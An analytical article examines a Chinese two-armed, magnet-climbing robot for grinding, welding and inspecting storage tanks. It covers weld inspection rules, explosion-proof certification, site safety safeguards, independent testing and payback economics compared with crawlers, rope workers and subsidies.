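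If a picture shows an unacceptable flaw, API requires the inspector to test the weld on either side of it. If that weld also fails, the inspector keeps testing until the limits of the bad weld are clear, or the builder replaces everything the same operator welded on that joint. Once the tank is finished, the crew normally fills it with water and looks for leaks.

### Giving the robot a probe

Ultrasound can replace X-rays for some weld inspections. A probe sends sound into the steel at an angle, and a flaw reflects part of it. Software uses the echo's travel time to work out the length of its path and then the flaw's depth. In a related method, time-of-flight diffraction, a probe on one side of the seam sends the sound, and a probe on the other side picks up what scatters from the ends of a flaw. The ministry allows this method for plates over 12 mm thick.

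API's rules for replacing X-rays with ultrasound suit machines. A computer has to record the scan, and the people who collect and analyse the data must pass a test on a plate with hidden flaws. A written plan has to set out the probe's position and movement so that someone else could repeat the scan, and a robot arm can follow such a plan more exactly than a hand can. But API only allows the substitution for plates at least 10 mm thick, which in the example means the lowest three of eight rings.

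In plate 13 to 19 mm thick, a buried flaw 2 mm high is acceptable if it is no more than 38 mm long, but the limit falls to 5 mm for a flaw 4 mm high. Surface flaws need another test, using magnetic powder or a dye. Flat, crack-like flaws fail at any length.

To give a valid reading against limits like these, the robot must keep the gap under the probe full of water or gel, because less than a thousandth of the sound crosses from air into steel. The liquid runs down a vertical wall, so it needs constant replacement. The surface must also be free of spatter and loose paint, and the arm must hold the probe flat. If the probe tilts by 1° on its film of water, a 60° beam in the steel turns by about 4°, because sound bends as it passes from water into steel. Near the far side of a 14 mm plate, the software would then place the flaw almost 2 mm from its true depth, an error as large as the flaw.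 A sprung holder that rests on the wall on its own feet would set the probe's angle more reliably than the arm.

The robot also has to know where along the seam the probe is. A small measuring wheel on the wall tracks this better than the drive wheels, which can slip. The crew also has to check the probe on a block with reflectors of known size, because otherwise a missing echo could mean that the probe isn't working.

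Xinhua's May report describes welding with one arm while scanning with the other, which makes little sense as a way to inspect the weld in progress. The fresh seam is hot enough to boil the water under the probe, more passes may follow, and hydrogen can crack strong steels hours or days after welding. The second arm could usefully check the shape of each bead with a camera or laser, or scan an older seam nearby.

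X-rays are even less suited to a single robot. The source has to be on one side of the wall and the film or detector on the other, so a second machine or a person inside the tank would have to line up with the robot. Under API's rules, the builder has to use this method on the thin upper rings, where the climb is longest.

### Sinopec's pipe-welding robot

Useful results have been reported for a different robot, which welds pipes. Sinopec Tenth Construction developed it with Nanjing University of Science and Technology, according to 科技日报's *机器人“焊将”可开展一条龙焊接作业* (2026). On a chemical plant project in Tengzhou, Shandong province, it welded 320 pipe seams, and all of them passed. Liu Jianguo, a senior welding technician at the company, says the robot is four times as fast as manual welding. One person in a control room can watch four robots.

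The newspaper gives the amount of work as 3,960 inch-diameters, the sum of the diameters of all the welded joints in inches. Multiplying by π gives 316 m of weld, which is about a metre per seam and less than half the total seam length of the example tank. Another job of 620 inch-diameters, or 49 m, took three days. If one robot did that job alone, it would need about 50 days for the example tank's 820 m, assuming pipe walls of similar thickness.

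The robot's perfect score on 320 seams is good evidence that it welds reliably, but doesn't prove that it never fails. Even if 1% of its seams would be rejected on average, there would be a 4% chance of seeing no rejects in 320. 科技日报 also doesn't report how many of the seams inspectors X-rayed. Some products do fail on the automated pipe production line that the company completed in February, which has a pass rate of over 99.8%.

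Pipes in a workshop are easier to weld than a tank wall in almost every way. The robot stands on a firm floor, out of the wind, with its wire and power next to it. The crew can turn the pipe under the torch so that the molten pool always lies flat, and no magnets grip the steel beside the arc. The seam is short and closes on itself, and if a weld fails, the crew can cut it out at ground level.

Even so, the robot was hard to develop. The developers already had a nine-axis welding robot in 2022 and released the first version of the new one in May 2023, but the present version only started work in January 2026. The root pass was the main difficulty because the right settings vary with the pipe's diameter, material and wall thickness, and with the surrounding temperature. A laser camera now finds the groove and measures its angle and gap. For each joint, the robot records the current, the voltage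 and the temperature between passes. Similar records would make spot checks on a tank more informative.

A fast welding robot speeds up the whole job less than it speeds up the welding, because someone still has to cut, move and fit the steel. CSCEC Science and Industry puts the gain from its robots at 22 to 40% across the production line, according to People's Daily Online.

Neither Shihe nor the reports on its tank robot give a defect rate or weld length, and the reports mention no welding procedure or operator approved under API 650 or GB 50128. The manager of the Jiangxi factory told 江西日报 that one robot can grind, inspect, weld and spray. But when explaining how shipyards keep the machine busy, the manager listed rust removal, spraying, grinding and inspection, not welding.

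## Keeping people and the site safe

Deng Jingyu, the manager of the Jiangxi factory, told 江西日报 that replacing people with robots removes the risk of falls, poisoning and explosions at the source. This is largely true of falls and poisoning, as long as nobody has to go up the wall or into the tank after the robot. But the robot can still cause an explosion, because grinding and welding make sparks. In the factory's demonstration, the operator sat three metres from the mock-up tank, far enough away to avoid the dust but too close to be safe from an explosion.

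### How people die on walls and in tanks

China recorded more than 19,800 workplace accidents from all causes in 2025, with over 18,000 deaths, according to Jiang (2026) in *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025*. In 2019, falls made up 415 of 773 accidents on building and municipal sites, or 54%, according to the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development. In 2025, Shanghai's Minhang district ordered checks on all its building sites after a fatal fall involving two people (*关于开展全区建筑工地防高坠专项整治行动的通知*).

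Hong Kong's construction industry had 21.3 accidents per 1,000 workers in 2025, almost twice the average for all the industries in the Labour Department's August 2026 bulletin. In the United States, falls, slips and trips caused 421 of 1,075 construction deaths in 2023, according to IPAF's *construction safety week 2025*, and 260 of the fatal falls were from between 6 and 30 feet (1.8 to 9 m). Those heights are within the lower half of a 20 m tank wall, so a robot that replaced workers only near the top would leave much of the risk in place. None of these figures covers tank work separately, so they can't show how many lives a climbing robot might save.

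Accidents in confined spaces are rarer but much deadlier. In Japan, hydrogen sulphide and lack of oxygen caused seven serious accidents in 2025, and 10 of the 14 victims died, according to the health and labour ministry's August 2026 notice. In China, the safety office of Xinyang, a city in Henan, listed seven confined-space accidents in the province between January and early July, five of them within four weeks (信阳市安全生产和防灾减灾救灾委员会办公室, 2026). The last killed three people who were repairing a water valve. None of the seven was in the chemical industry, but tanks have the same dangers. In October 2025, four contract workers died while cleaning a lubricant tank at a steelworks in Xinjiang (GMT8 Press, *State Council Safety Commission Office reported a typical case of poisoning*, 2025).

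A new national standard for work in confined spaces, GB 46768, *有限空间作业安全技术规范* (2025), came into force on 1 May 2026, less than three weeks after CCTV's broadcast from Tangshan. It defines a confined space as a closed or partly closed place that people can enter but that isn't designed as a permanent workplace, and where harmful or flammable substances can build up or oxygen can run short. Xinyang's plan for enforcing the standard lists storage tanks among the places to check.

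### New tanks and used tanks

A new tank contains only air, and the main dangers inside are falls, welding fumes, grinding dust and summer heat. Welding gas can displace oxygen, but only slowly in a large tank. The first example tank, 40 m across and 20 m high, holds about 25,000 cubic metres of air. Lowering its oxygen from 20.9% to 19.5%, a common limit for entry, would take about 1,700 cubic metres of gas, or 1,400 hours of welding at 20 litres a minute. The danger of low oxygen is in pits and corners, where argon or carbon dioxide can collect because both are heavier than air.

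Painting makes even a new tank dangerous. One litre of xylene, a common paint solvent, evaporates into about 200 litres of vapour, enough to make 20 cubic metres of air flammable. If the robot sprays half a litre of paint a minute and half of that is solvent, the crew needs to blow in about 3,000 cubic metres of fresh air an hour to keep the average concentration below a tenth of the flammable limit, though it will be higher close to the nozzle.

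A tank that has held chemicals may be dangerous before anyone starts work. Disturbed sludge gives off vapour, and liquid can remain in pipes or under the floor plates. Rusting steel also uses up oxygen in a closed tank. Crews therefore disconnect and drain the tank, clean and ventilate it, and then test the air at several heights. 厦门市工业和信息化局's *先进安全应急装备推广目录（工业领域 2024版）* (2024) lists monitors that show levels of oxygen, combustible gas, hydrogen sulphide and carbon monoxide. They also raise an alarm if a crew starts work without ventilating the tank and testing the air.

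CCTV filmed the tank robot at a construction site, so its demonstration is no evidence that the robot can work safely around flammable vapour.

### Why certified motors don't make welding safe

Engineers divide places with flammable gas into zones according to how likely an explosive mixture is. EVSINT's *Explosion-Proof Cobots for Hazardous Environments*, a vendor's guide, gives typical examples. In Zone 0, such as the inside of a tank in use, an explosive mixture is present continuously. In Zone 1, such as near tank openings, it is likely during normal operation. In Zone 2, which covers much of the rest of a plant, it appears only when something goes wrong. Dust has corresponding zones, numbered 20 to 22.

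A robot is explosion-proof if it "does not itself become a source of ignition", in the words of JSME's *Explosion-proof robot that automatically patrols and inspects plants in flammable gas environments*. One way is to put the motors and connectors in sealed cavities and feed in clean, dry gas, so that vapour can't reach a spark. The Shanghai firm 新时达 does this in its factory robots, according to *上岗高危岗位！嘉定这款国产防爆机器人实力出圈* (2026). Another way is to use a housing strong enough to contain an explosion, with joints so narrow that escaping gas cools before it can ignite anything outside. A third is to run circuits on so little energy that their sparks are too weak to ignite the vapour.

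All three methods protect the robot's own electrical parts. A welding arc can't go in a housing because it has to touch the wall, and it also has far too much energy. At 24 volts and 200 amps, an arc releases the 0.25 millijoules needed to ignite propane in about 50 billionths of a second. Each grinding spark is less likely to ignite gas, but a disc throws off thousands of them, and a motor's certificate doesn't cover them. The work also heats the steel. Equipment with the common T4 rating must keep its surfaces below 135°C, and a fresh weld can stay hotter than that for several minutes after the arc goes out.

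For welding and grinding, plants use a hot-work permit, a signed approval for one job at one place and time. China's rules for companies that handle hazardous chemicals are in GB 30871 (2022), which requires an air test no more than 30 minutes before the work starts. Flammable gas may make up at most 0.5% of the air, or 0.2% if the gas can burn at concentrations below 4%. Permits for the riskier classes of hot work last no more than eight hours, so a robot that welds around the clock would need at least three a day. The standard also forbids painting with flammable solvents within 10 m of hot work, or directly above or below it. This rules out one of the more attractive ways to use two of these robots, with one grinding and the other painting close behind.

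Once a crew has made an area free of gas, people can weld there with ordinary equipment, and so can an uncertified robot. A certificate helps with jobs that make no sparks, such as spraying paint or inspecting a tank next to others in use. For grinding and welding, it mostly adds protection against unexpected vapour, and only if a gas detector stops the tools in time.

### What Shihe's certificate covers

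In July, 江西日报 reported that Shihe Robotics had recently received China's first explosion-proof certificate for a product "of its kind". The newspaper described protection for the motors, circuits and housing, but gave no model, zone or certificate number. It mentioned the certificate soon after describing the company's new AI robot for ships, so a reader could easily assume the certificate covers the two-armed machine.

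That seems doubtful. The only explosion-proof robot in ROBOT++'s catalogue is the HighMate Ex, a crawler without arms that cleans steel with water jets. It is rated Ex d ib IIB T4 Gb. The "d" stands for strong housings, "ib" for low-energy circuits, "IIB" for a group of gases that includes ethylene but not hydrogen, and "Gb" for protection suitable for Zone 1. The catalogue's grinding and welding robots have no such rating, and the two-armed robot isn't listed.

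The tank robot's weight is another reason to doubt that the certificate covers it. The HighMate Ex weighs 100 kg, 9 kg more than the ordinary V40 water-jet crawler, although it carries 30 kg less and cleans at most 70 square metres an hour instead of 100. Explosion protection may not account for all of the extra weight, but heavy, sealed housings do add to it, and they trap heat. In *防爆巡检机器人的竞争分水岭开始出现* (2026), Hu Xiaodong, the technology chief of the inspection-robot maker 七腾, told 经济观察网 that it is hard to combine explosion protection with heat removal, or low weight with long battery life. The tank robot has twelve arm joints, each with its own motor, yet weighs only 90 kg. Unless Shihe has found a much lighter way to protect all the joints, the certificate more likely belongs to a crawler.

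"First of its kind" must also refer to a narrow category, perhaps wall-climbing robots. A wheeled inspection robot from another Chinese company already had nearly the same rating, according to PROCESS Worldwide's *New Explosion-Proof Inspection Robot Showcased in Iran*. The four-legged ANYmal X has international certification for Zone 1, according to JPT. In July, the firm 若愚科技 claimed China's first explosion-proof approval for a wheeled humanoid, ITBear reported.

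Even a Zone 1 certificate wouldn't allow a robot into a tank full of vapour. According to TWI, the European project TankRob, which developed a tank-inspection robot, aimed for Zone 0 certification of its test electronics. Shihe's catalogue advertises the HighMate Ex for use inside tanks, but that use makes sense only after someone has emptied and ventilated them. A buyer should ask for the certificate and check that it names the exact model, with the arms and tools fitted.

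### When the robot fails

A 90 kg robot that falls from 20 m hits the ground at 71 km/h. Site operators have to plan for this danger, which doesn't exist when people work from scaffolding, and for several others. Shihe hasn't published its failure procedures, so the safeguards below are what a careful operator would ask for.

| Danger | Safeguard | Test on site |
|---|---|---|
| The robot comes off the wall | A separate fall-arrest line from an anchor above | Drop a dead weight as heavy as the loaded robot half a metre on the line, close to the ground |
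| The cable snags or tears | A cable guide, a drive that stops when the pull rises, and a breaker against electric shock | Tie the cable to a spring scale, drive away slowly and note the force at which the robot stops |
| Power fails | Brakes on the wheels and arms that close without power | Pull the plug with the loaded robot half a metre up, mark the wheels and check them an hour later |
| The signal fails | An automatic stop of the wheels, arms, arc and disc | Cut the link while the robot drives, and again while it grinds a scrap plate |
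| Magnets crush a hand | A mounting frame with handles well away from the steel | Mount the robot with clay-filled gloves wherever a hand might go |
| Tools or sparks hit people below | A fenced area, a guard on the disc and fire blankets | Grind at full height with the area empty, mark where sparks land and put the fence further out |

The fall-arrest line has to suit the robot's full weight. If the robot falls freely for a height *h* and the line then stops it over a distance *s*, the average force on the line is

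*F* = *mg*(1 + *h*/*s*).

Stopping a 1 m fall within half a metre takes a force of 2.6 kN for the bare robot, but 7.1 kN with the 150 kg of tools that Shihe claims it can carry. Shock absorbers made for people typically limit the force to 6 kN on a body of about 100 kg, so equipment from a climbing shop may not be strong enough.

The anchor also has to follow the robot around the tank. If the robot is 10 m below the anchor and 5 m to one side when it comes loose, it swings across the wall and reaches about 17 km/h at the lowest point, where it could hit a pipe or a ladder. Shihe's catalogue is inconsistent about backup lines. The company advertises two backup cables for suction robots that clean buildings, but one selling point of its 30 kg robot for wind turbines is that it needs no fall arrester.

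When the robot loses its control signal, reconnecting is more dangerous than stopping. At 10 m a minute, the top speed of several of Shihe's crawlers, a robot that waits half a second before stopping travels only 8 cm. But by the time the signal returns, the operator's hands have probably moved, and the arms could jump to match them. The software should keep the arms still until the operator deliberately takes control again. A weak signal should be tested separately, because a link that drops every few seconds may never trigger the automatic stop.

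The magnets are most dangerous while the crew is mounting the robot. In the earlier example, they pull with 9.4 kN at 5 mm from the steel. By the simple formula for magnetic gaps, they pull with about 1.2 kN at 50 mm, as much as the weight of a heavy adult, so nobody could hold the robot back by hand as it gets closer and the force grows. People with pacemakers should also stay away, because a strong magnet can change how the device works.

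A 125 mm disc turning 10,000 times a minute has a rim speed of 65 metres a second. A fragment thrown from 20 m up could in theory land 130 m away, though air resistance would shorten its flight. No site can fence off that much ground, so the guard on the disc matters more than a fence around the area below.

### Who still has to climb

Workers can put the robot on the wall at ground level, but someone has to go to the top to attach the anchor for its safety line. They can use the stairs and roof railing on a finished tank, but the top ring of a half-built tank may have neither. Inspectors may still have to go up to check the steel and paint.

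A stuck robot is hard to recover. With its brakes locked and a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot in the example resists sliding with 4.7 kN. A winch would need 5.6 kN to drag it upwards, more than six times the robot's weight, and the dragging would scrape the paint. A brake release that works from the ground would let the crew lower the robot on a rope instead. Without one, a worker has to climb to the robot on ropes and work beside strong magnets and a damaged machine, which may be more dangerous than the job the robot took over.

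Recovering a robot from inside a tank could kill people. In August 2025 three people died on a building site in Shenzhen after workers entered a space without enough oxygen. According to 深圳市应急管理局's *深圳大鹏滨海健康产业园二期主体工程“8·18”较大窒息事故调查报告*, nobody had identified it as a confined space, and a reckless rescue attempt made the accident worse. A robot doesn't need urgent rescue, so the crew can leave it on the wall for a day while they ventilate the tank and test the air. But they need to plan for entry in advance, with a permit, a gas meter and a trained team, even if they don't expect anyone to go in.

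### Which standards apply

No single standard covers a two-armed robot that climbs, grinds and welds. ISO 10218 (2025), the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers matters such as emergency stops and keeping people away from moving arms. It is a useful basis for the upper body, but it was not written for robots that can fall off a wall.

China's industry ministry issued a standard system for humanoids and other embodied AI in February 2026, according to Newsgd's *Science fiction becomes reality*. The system is a framework for standards that committees then have to write, so a robot can't pass or fail it. Much of the safety debate about humanoids concerns balance, because a two-legged robot may fall over when its power is cut. The tank robot should stay on the wall without power if, as seems likely, its magnets are permanent and its brakes close by themselves.

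Standards for robots in explosive areas are closer to what a chemical plant needs. UL 6260, from the American testing company UL Solutions, covers remotely operated robots in hazardous locations. For the first UL 6260 certificate, testers examined an inspection robot for fire, explosion, electric shock and mechanical hazards, including with faults present, according to iGrow News' *ExRobotics Receives First UL 6260 Certification for Hazardous Location Inspection Robot*. In August, 中金在线 reported that drafting of a Chinese industry standard for inspection robots in explosive gas had begun only in the summer of 2026. The standard's title covers inspection systems, so it may not help with grinding or welding.

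### What an independent test could look like

Shangyu, a district in Zhejiang with a large chemical park, has gone further than most places in testing robots before they start work. In July 2026 it opened a laboratory with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. A four-legged inspection robot at Ruihua Chemical earned the institute's first certificate for embodied AI in the chemical industry, according to *化工领域首张具身智能基准测试证书落地上虞* (2026), a report on the news site 浙江在线. The testers checked whether robots could plan a route, measure temperatures accurately in the heat, read corroded gauges and get out of narrow gaps, repeating each test at least 20 times. The robot completed 92.5% to 95% of its tasks, depending on the category, and also underwent a two-month trial in the plant.

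These rates are less precise than they look. Twenty trials scored as pass or fail can only give multiples of 5%, so the 92.5% must come from more trials, an average or partial marks. If the robot succeeded in 37 of 40 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 97%. That uncertainty is acceptable for inspection, where a failed reading can be repeated and a person checks the alarms. When the robot reported an overheated pipe on 24 July, an operator reviewed the data before anyone acted.

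A similar test would suit the tank robot's ordinary work. An outside laboratory could give the robot 40 rust patches, some of them damp, on a curved steel plate and count how many it cleans to the agreed grade without gouging the steel. Companies that want Beijing's subsidy for the first use of a new robot already have to submit something similar, an accredited laboratory's report on the product's listed performance figures, according to the city's application guide.

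The safety functions need a stricter approach because testing alone can't show that they are reliable enough. If the brakes hold in all 20 test power cuts, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is probably below 1%, and even 1% would be far too high for a machine hanging above people. The site therefore needs backups that don't fail for the same reasons as the systems they back up. If the robot's grip fails once in 1,000 shifts and the safety line fails in one fall out of 1,000, the robot reaches the ground about once in a million shifts. That holds only if the two failures are independent, and they aren't if the same worker, in a hurry, skips the checks on both.

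## Deciding whether the robot is worth using

CCTV announced in April that the tank robot had gone into operation. This is compatible with the prototypes, small batches and demonstration projects that Shihe Robotics described in 网易's June article, since a demonstration on a construction site is also work. But a buyer can learn little from the announcement about whether the robot saves money. In 虎嗅's October interview, a former co-founder of a robotics supplier argued that a robot's arrival in a factory only shows that the customer is testing it. It is more useful to know whether the customer pays from its research budget or its production budget. Nobody has reported who paid for the robot's work in Tangshan, or whether anyone did.

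Since July, neither Shihe nor any customer seems to have announced an order for the two-armed robot, named a worksite or published measured results. Most Chinese humanoids are at a similar stage. According to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, companies mostly use them for limited tasks in small trials at single sites. 虎嗅's August article suggests waiting for repeat orders, because a customer that has worked out the costs is unlikely to buy a second robot if the first lost money.

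### Where the six months come from

Xu told NetEase in June that a robot with one function might pay for itself in two years, and one with four functions in six months to a year. Deng Jingyu, the manager of the Jiangxi factory, repeated these figures to Jiangxi Daily and added that the robot is hardly ever idle in a shipyard. Neither said what the robot costs or how much it saves a year.

The six months are simply two years divided by four. If a robot costs *P* and each of its *n* functions saves *S* a year, the payback time is

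*T* = *P*/(*nS*).

The robot can pay for itself in six months only if all four functions save the same amount and customers need all of them, with no two jobs falling on the same day. It also can't cost more than a single-purpose machine, even though it has two arms. The single-purpose machine must be idle at least three quarters of the time, or there isn't enough time in the year for the other three jobs. If it already works half the time, the extra functions can at most double the savings, so payback takes at least twelve months.

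A buyer can make a better estimate from the saving per working day:

*T* = *P*/(*D*(*mw* − *c*)),

where *D* is the number of days a year the robot works, *m* the number of workers it replaces, *w* what a worker costs per day and *c* the daily cost of running the robot. Suppose it costs 500,000 yuan and does the work of five people, the lower end of Shihe's claim for its hull crawler. A worker costs 600 yuan a day, based on the 150,000 yuan a year that 普华永道 gives as the upper figure for a welder. Running the robot costs 1,500 yuan a day, for an operator, an assistant and 300 yuan of discs, repairs and transport. All of these are assumptions, not Shihe's prices.

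| Situation | Saving per day | Days a year | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works every working day | 1,500 yuan | 250 | 16 months |
| Operator manages without an assistant | 2,100 yuan | 250 | 11 months |
| Seven tool changes a day, 14 minutes each | 900 yuan | 250 | 27 months |
| Work for only 100 days | 1,500 yuan | 100 | 40 months |
| Seven tool changes and only 100 days | 900 yuan | 100 | 67 months |
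| Robot does the work of three people | 300 yuan | 250 | 80 months |

To pay for itself in six months, the robot would have to work every day and replace about nine people. If it replaced only two and a half, it would save nothing, because its crew, discs, repairs and transport would together cost as much as the workers it replaced.

This is a serious problem for a robot whose arms copy one person's movements. An operator who can't feel what the robot touches is unlikely to grind faster than someone holding the grinder. According to MERICS, the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoids, has said that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. If wages are the only saving, the tank robot would probably lose money until it can do most of the work without an operator.

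Avoiding scaffolding could change that. If scaffolding costs 40 yuan per square metre of wall, covering the 2,500-square-metre outside of the first example tank would cost 100,000 yuan. A robot that broke even on wages but avoided scaffolding on five such tanks a year would pay for itself in that time. But the saving disappears if inspectors or painters need the scaffolding anyway.

For comparison, PwC (普华永道) estimates that a factory welding robot costs 150,000 to 300,000 yuan with basic installation, plus 30,000 to 50,000 yuan a year for maintenance, energy and operation. If it replaced one welder costing 120,000 to 150,000 yuan a year, it would pay for itself in 15 months at best and more than four years at worst. These figures are for standard work on a factory floor, and the running costs would cover only a fraction of an operator's time.

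Manufacturers usually want their money back in about two years. MERICS cites a calculation by the brokerage Guotai Securities that a humanoid replacing one worker at 80,000 yuan a year can therefore cost at most 160,000 yuan. The average Chinese model costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Workers at height cost more than 80,000 yuan a year, so the tank robot could be worth a higher price, but only if it works as fast as they do.

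### Four hundred workers or twenty machines

Shihe's strongest evidence comes from its older hull crawlers. According to 网易's June article, blasting and painting a 100,000-tonne cargo ship by hand takes five or six days, with 200 workers on the day shift and 200 on the night shift. With crawlers, it takes about 20 machines, 20 operators and three days.

The manual job therefore takes 2,000 to 2,400 worker-days, while the robot job takes 60, or 120 if a second group of operators works at night. By this count, each worker gets 17 to 40 times as much done with the robot. Yet in 网易's August interview, Xu said one machine was five to six times as efficient as a person. The company told Ma that its crawler increased cleaning efficiency fivefold and cut costs by 30 to 50%.

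These figures measure different things. The fivefold gain presumably compares how much steel one machine and one worker clean in the same time. Even if the 20 crawlers work both shifts for three days, they do only as much cleaning as 600 to 720 worker-days of manual labour. That leaves at least 1,280 worker-days of the manual job unexplained. Some must be painting, which 网易 includes in the manual job but doesn't clearly include in the robots' three days. Others are probably spent moving the hundred or so lifting platforms and clearing away used grit. Unless both sides cover the same tasks, the comparison makes the robots look better than they are.

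Total costs fall by less than labour costs because the crawlers, pumps and water treatment also cost money. Suppose wages make up 60% of the bill for manual work and the robots remove 95% of them. That saves 57% of the bill. If the new equipment costs 7 to 27% of the old bill, the net saving is the 30 to 50% that Shihe claims. Shihe's figures may all be true, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

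In a shipyard, much of the robot's benefit comes from finishing sooner. Xu compares a dry dock to a restaurant, which earns more when tables free up sooner. If a ship leaves two or three days early, the yard can bring in the next one. Tank owners usually gain less, because emptying, cleaning and ventilating a used tank takes time whether a robot or a person does the grinding. On a new tank, the crew still has to finish the pipework and the water test.

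Ships also suit crawlers better than tanks do. Ma gives typical dimensions of 250 m by 21 m for a large hull, so its two sides total about 10,000 square metres, four times the outside wall of the example tank. The next ship comes to the same dock, while a tank robot has to travel to its next job with its cable, safety line and crew. Most importantly, the hull crawlers strip steel with water jets, so their results are almost no help in estimating how fast two arms can grind rust spots or weld.

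### What Shihe is selling

According to 江西日报, Shihe sold more than 200 machines and sets of equipment in the first half of 2026 for over 100 million yuan, 60% more than a year earlier. That averages roughly 500,000 yuan per item. A complete robot may cost considerably more, because some of these items were probably pumps or other accessories. Shihe was still making the two-armed robot in small batches at the end of June, so that model can't account for many of the sales. The factory's production schedule was full until November, but we can't tell how many robots customers had ordered without knowing its monthly output.

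These sales still count in Shihe's favour, because it mostly sells working machines to shipyards and petrochemical companies. By contrast, about 70% of the 5,511 humanoids Unitree shipped went to universities, research institutes and technology companies' development departments, according to 虎嗅's August article. ITBear lists the shipbuilder CSSC, the Dutch tank-storage company Vopak and the oil company Saudi Aramco among Shihe's customers. Vopak and Aramco own many tanks, but ITBear doesn't say what they bought.

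Shihe's July funding round, led by 强港资本 and 中际控股 according to TMTPost, makes it more likely that the company will still be able to supply spare parts in five years. It is weaker evidence that the two-armed robot is worth using, because the investors were buying a share of the whole company.

In its early years, Shihe rented out its crawler and took on whole cleaning jobs, using that work to fix the machine's problems. This suggests that a tank owner could try the robot cautiously by paying for each square metre of steel or metre of weld that passes inspection. Shihe would then bear the cost of slow work and breakdowns. But a rented robot is weaker evidence of success than a sold one. As 虎嗅 pointed out in August, rentals can increase a maker's deployments while leaving it with the risk that its machines lose value.

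### Crawlers, ropes or two arms

For stripping a whole wall, a single-purpose crawler is the better choice. At 50 square metres an hour, half the maximum rate of Shihe's V40, it would clean the outside of the example tank in 50 hours. If a robot arm grinds 3 square metres an hour and drives for three minutes between quarter-square-metre patches of rust, each patch takes eight minutes. In 50 hours the arm could treat 375 patches, less than 4% of the wall.

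The arm can be slower and still cheaper because it leaves sound paint alone. If painting costs 60 yuan per square metre, repainting the stripped wall costs 150,000 yuan. If each robot costs 1,900 yuan a day, including 400 for wear, the arm would be cheaper until about a third of the wall was rusty. Owners would probably have the whole wall repainted well before then.

For scattered patches, though, the main alternative to the robot is workers on ropes. Two workers cost 1,200 yuan a day by the earlier assumption, 700 less than the robot. If the robot only matched their pace, the owner would be paying an extra 700 yuan a day to keep two people off the ropes. Many owners might consider that worthwhile, but the reason would be safety rather than a six-month payback. For a few repairs near a ladder, ropes or a lifting platform will nearly always be cheaper.

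Customers can also get several functions from a robot without arms. BingooRobot's crawler does three jobs and plans its own route, according to Xinhua. If its tools work as described, it could gain most of the extra working days on which Shihe bases its payback claim. A buyer would have to compare prices and test both machines.

Some owners only need to know how much steel is left in the tank wall. The American company Gecko Robotics sells inspections in which magnetic crawlers measure wall thickness with ultrasound. Arms wouldn't help with that job, and the results may show that the wall doesn't need repair.

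PwC argues that a human-like shape is worthwhile when a robot can use tools and spaces made for people, but that it may otherwise cost more and be less reliable. A bare steel wall has no stairs, doors or handles, and the tank robot carries its own special tools. Its human-like arms mainly make remote control easier, because the operator can guide them with natural movements.

A second arm helps most when a repair alternates between grinding and welding. With one arm, a weld repair in three passes might need six tool changes, which would take 84 minutes at the earlier estimate of 14 minutes each. At 1,900 yuan for an eight-hour day, that time costs about 330 yuan. If the second arm adds 100,000 yuan to the price, it pays for itself after about 300 such repairs. A contractor who maintains many tanks could do that many, but the owner of one tank almost certainly wouldn't.

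### Too few workers, or too little work

Xu estimates that 10 million people in China work at height. He told NetEase in August that young people avoid these jobs because they are dangerous, so the jobs are among the best-paid manual work and easier for a robot to do profitably. Zhang Minglu, the chairman of BingooRobot, told Xinhua that robots are "critical to solving this chronic labor shortage".

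Both men sell robots, but a shortage is plausible. Although MERICS reports youth unemployment of about 17%, people without work may still refuse to grind steel on a rope at the current wage. Better pay and safer platforms could also attract some of them.

In the shipyard example, replacing 2,000 worker-days with 60 removes almost eight years of one person's work from each ship, although some of that may be painting that people still do. Former rope workers would make good robot operators because they can recognise bad rust and a badly ground surface. But a yard that replaces 400 workers with 20 operators, or 40 on two shifts, can retrain at most one in ten for those jobs.

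PwC expects robots to spread first in dangerous and heavy work, between 2026 and 2028, and thinks the overall effect on jobs will stay small until about 2031. It also expects more jobs in running and maintaining robots, but warns that low-skilled workers will at first lose more jobs than they gain. PwC isn't entirely independent, since it thanks executives of several robot makers for their advice. MERICS is more worried, noting that China has nearly 300 million migrant workers, many with insecure jobs and no safety net, and that the government doesn't intend to build a welfare state. Official documents tend to describe AI as empowering workers rather than replacing them.

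### Public money

The Chinese government wants companies to use robots even before they clearly pay for themselves. Its "Robot Plus" programme encourages makers to improve their machines at real worksites. MERICS reports that a national fund and three regional ones have set aside one trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics and other new technologies, and that some provinces and cities cover up to 30% of the cost of automation projects.

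If such a subsidy covered 30% of the robot's 500,000-yuan price, the payback in the table's first row would fall from 16 months to 11. That would meet Shihe's promise of less than a year with the robot doing the same amount of work. No report shows that the tank robot's customers receive subsidies, but anyone using their experience as a guide would have reason to ask whether they do.

Local officials also help find customers. Deng told 江西日报 that the development zone in Jiujiang had acted as a "super salesman" and connected the company with local shipbuilders and petrochemical firms. Such introductions can get a useful machine its first trial, but they also give customers a reason to accept the robot that is largely unrelated to how well it works.

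State-owned companies place some of the largest orders. One energy company in Yibin, Sichuan province, planned to buy 500 robots and related equipment, and the leading bid was 236 million yuan, according to 许 (2026), in *超2亿机器人大单，银河通用拿下*. China.org.cn's *China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (2026) reports that China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. That figure doesn't show how many of them do profitable work. According to MERICS, an official at China's economic planning agency has publicly warned that the crowded humanoid market could produce more robots than anyone needs.

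The power company State Grid may be a better guide to what industrial customers want. It plans to buy about 8,500 robots this year for 6.8 billion yuan, an average of 800,000 yuan each, 许 reports. About 8,000 of them are four-legged or two-armed robots for dangerous work, and only 500 are humanoids, according to 虎嗅's August article. Shihe's robot, with two arms on a magnetic base, is more like the larger group. At that average price, State Grid evidently doesn't insist on cheap machines.
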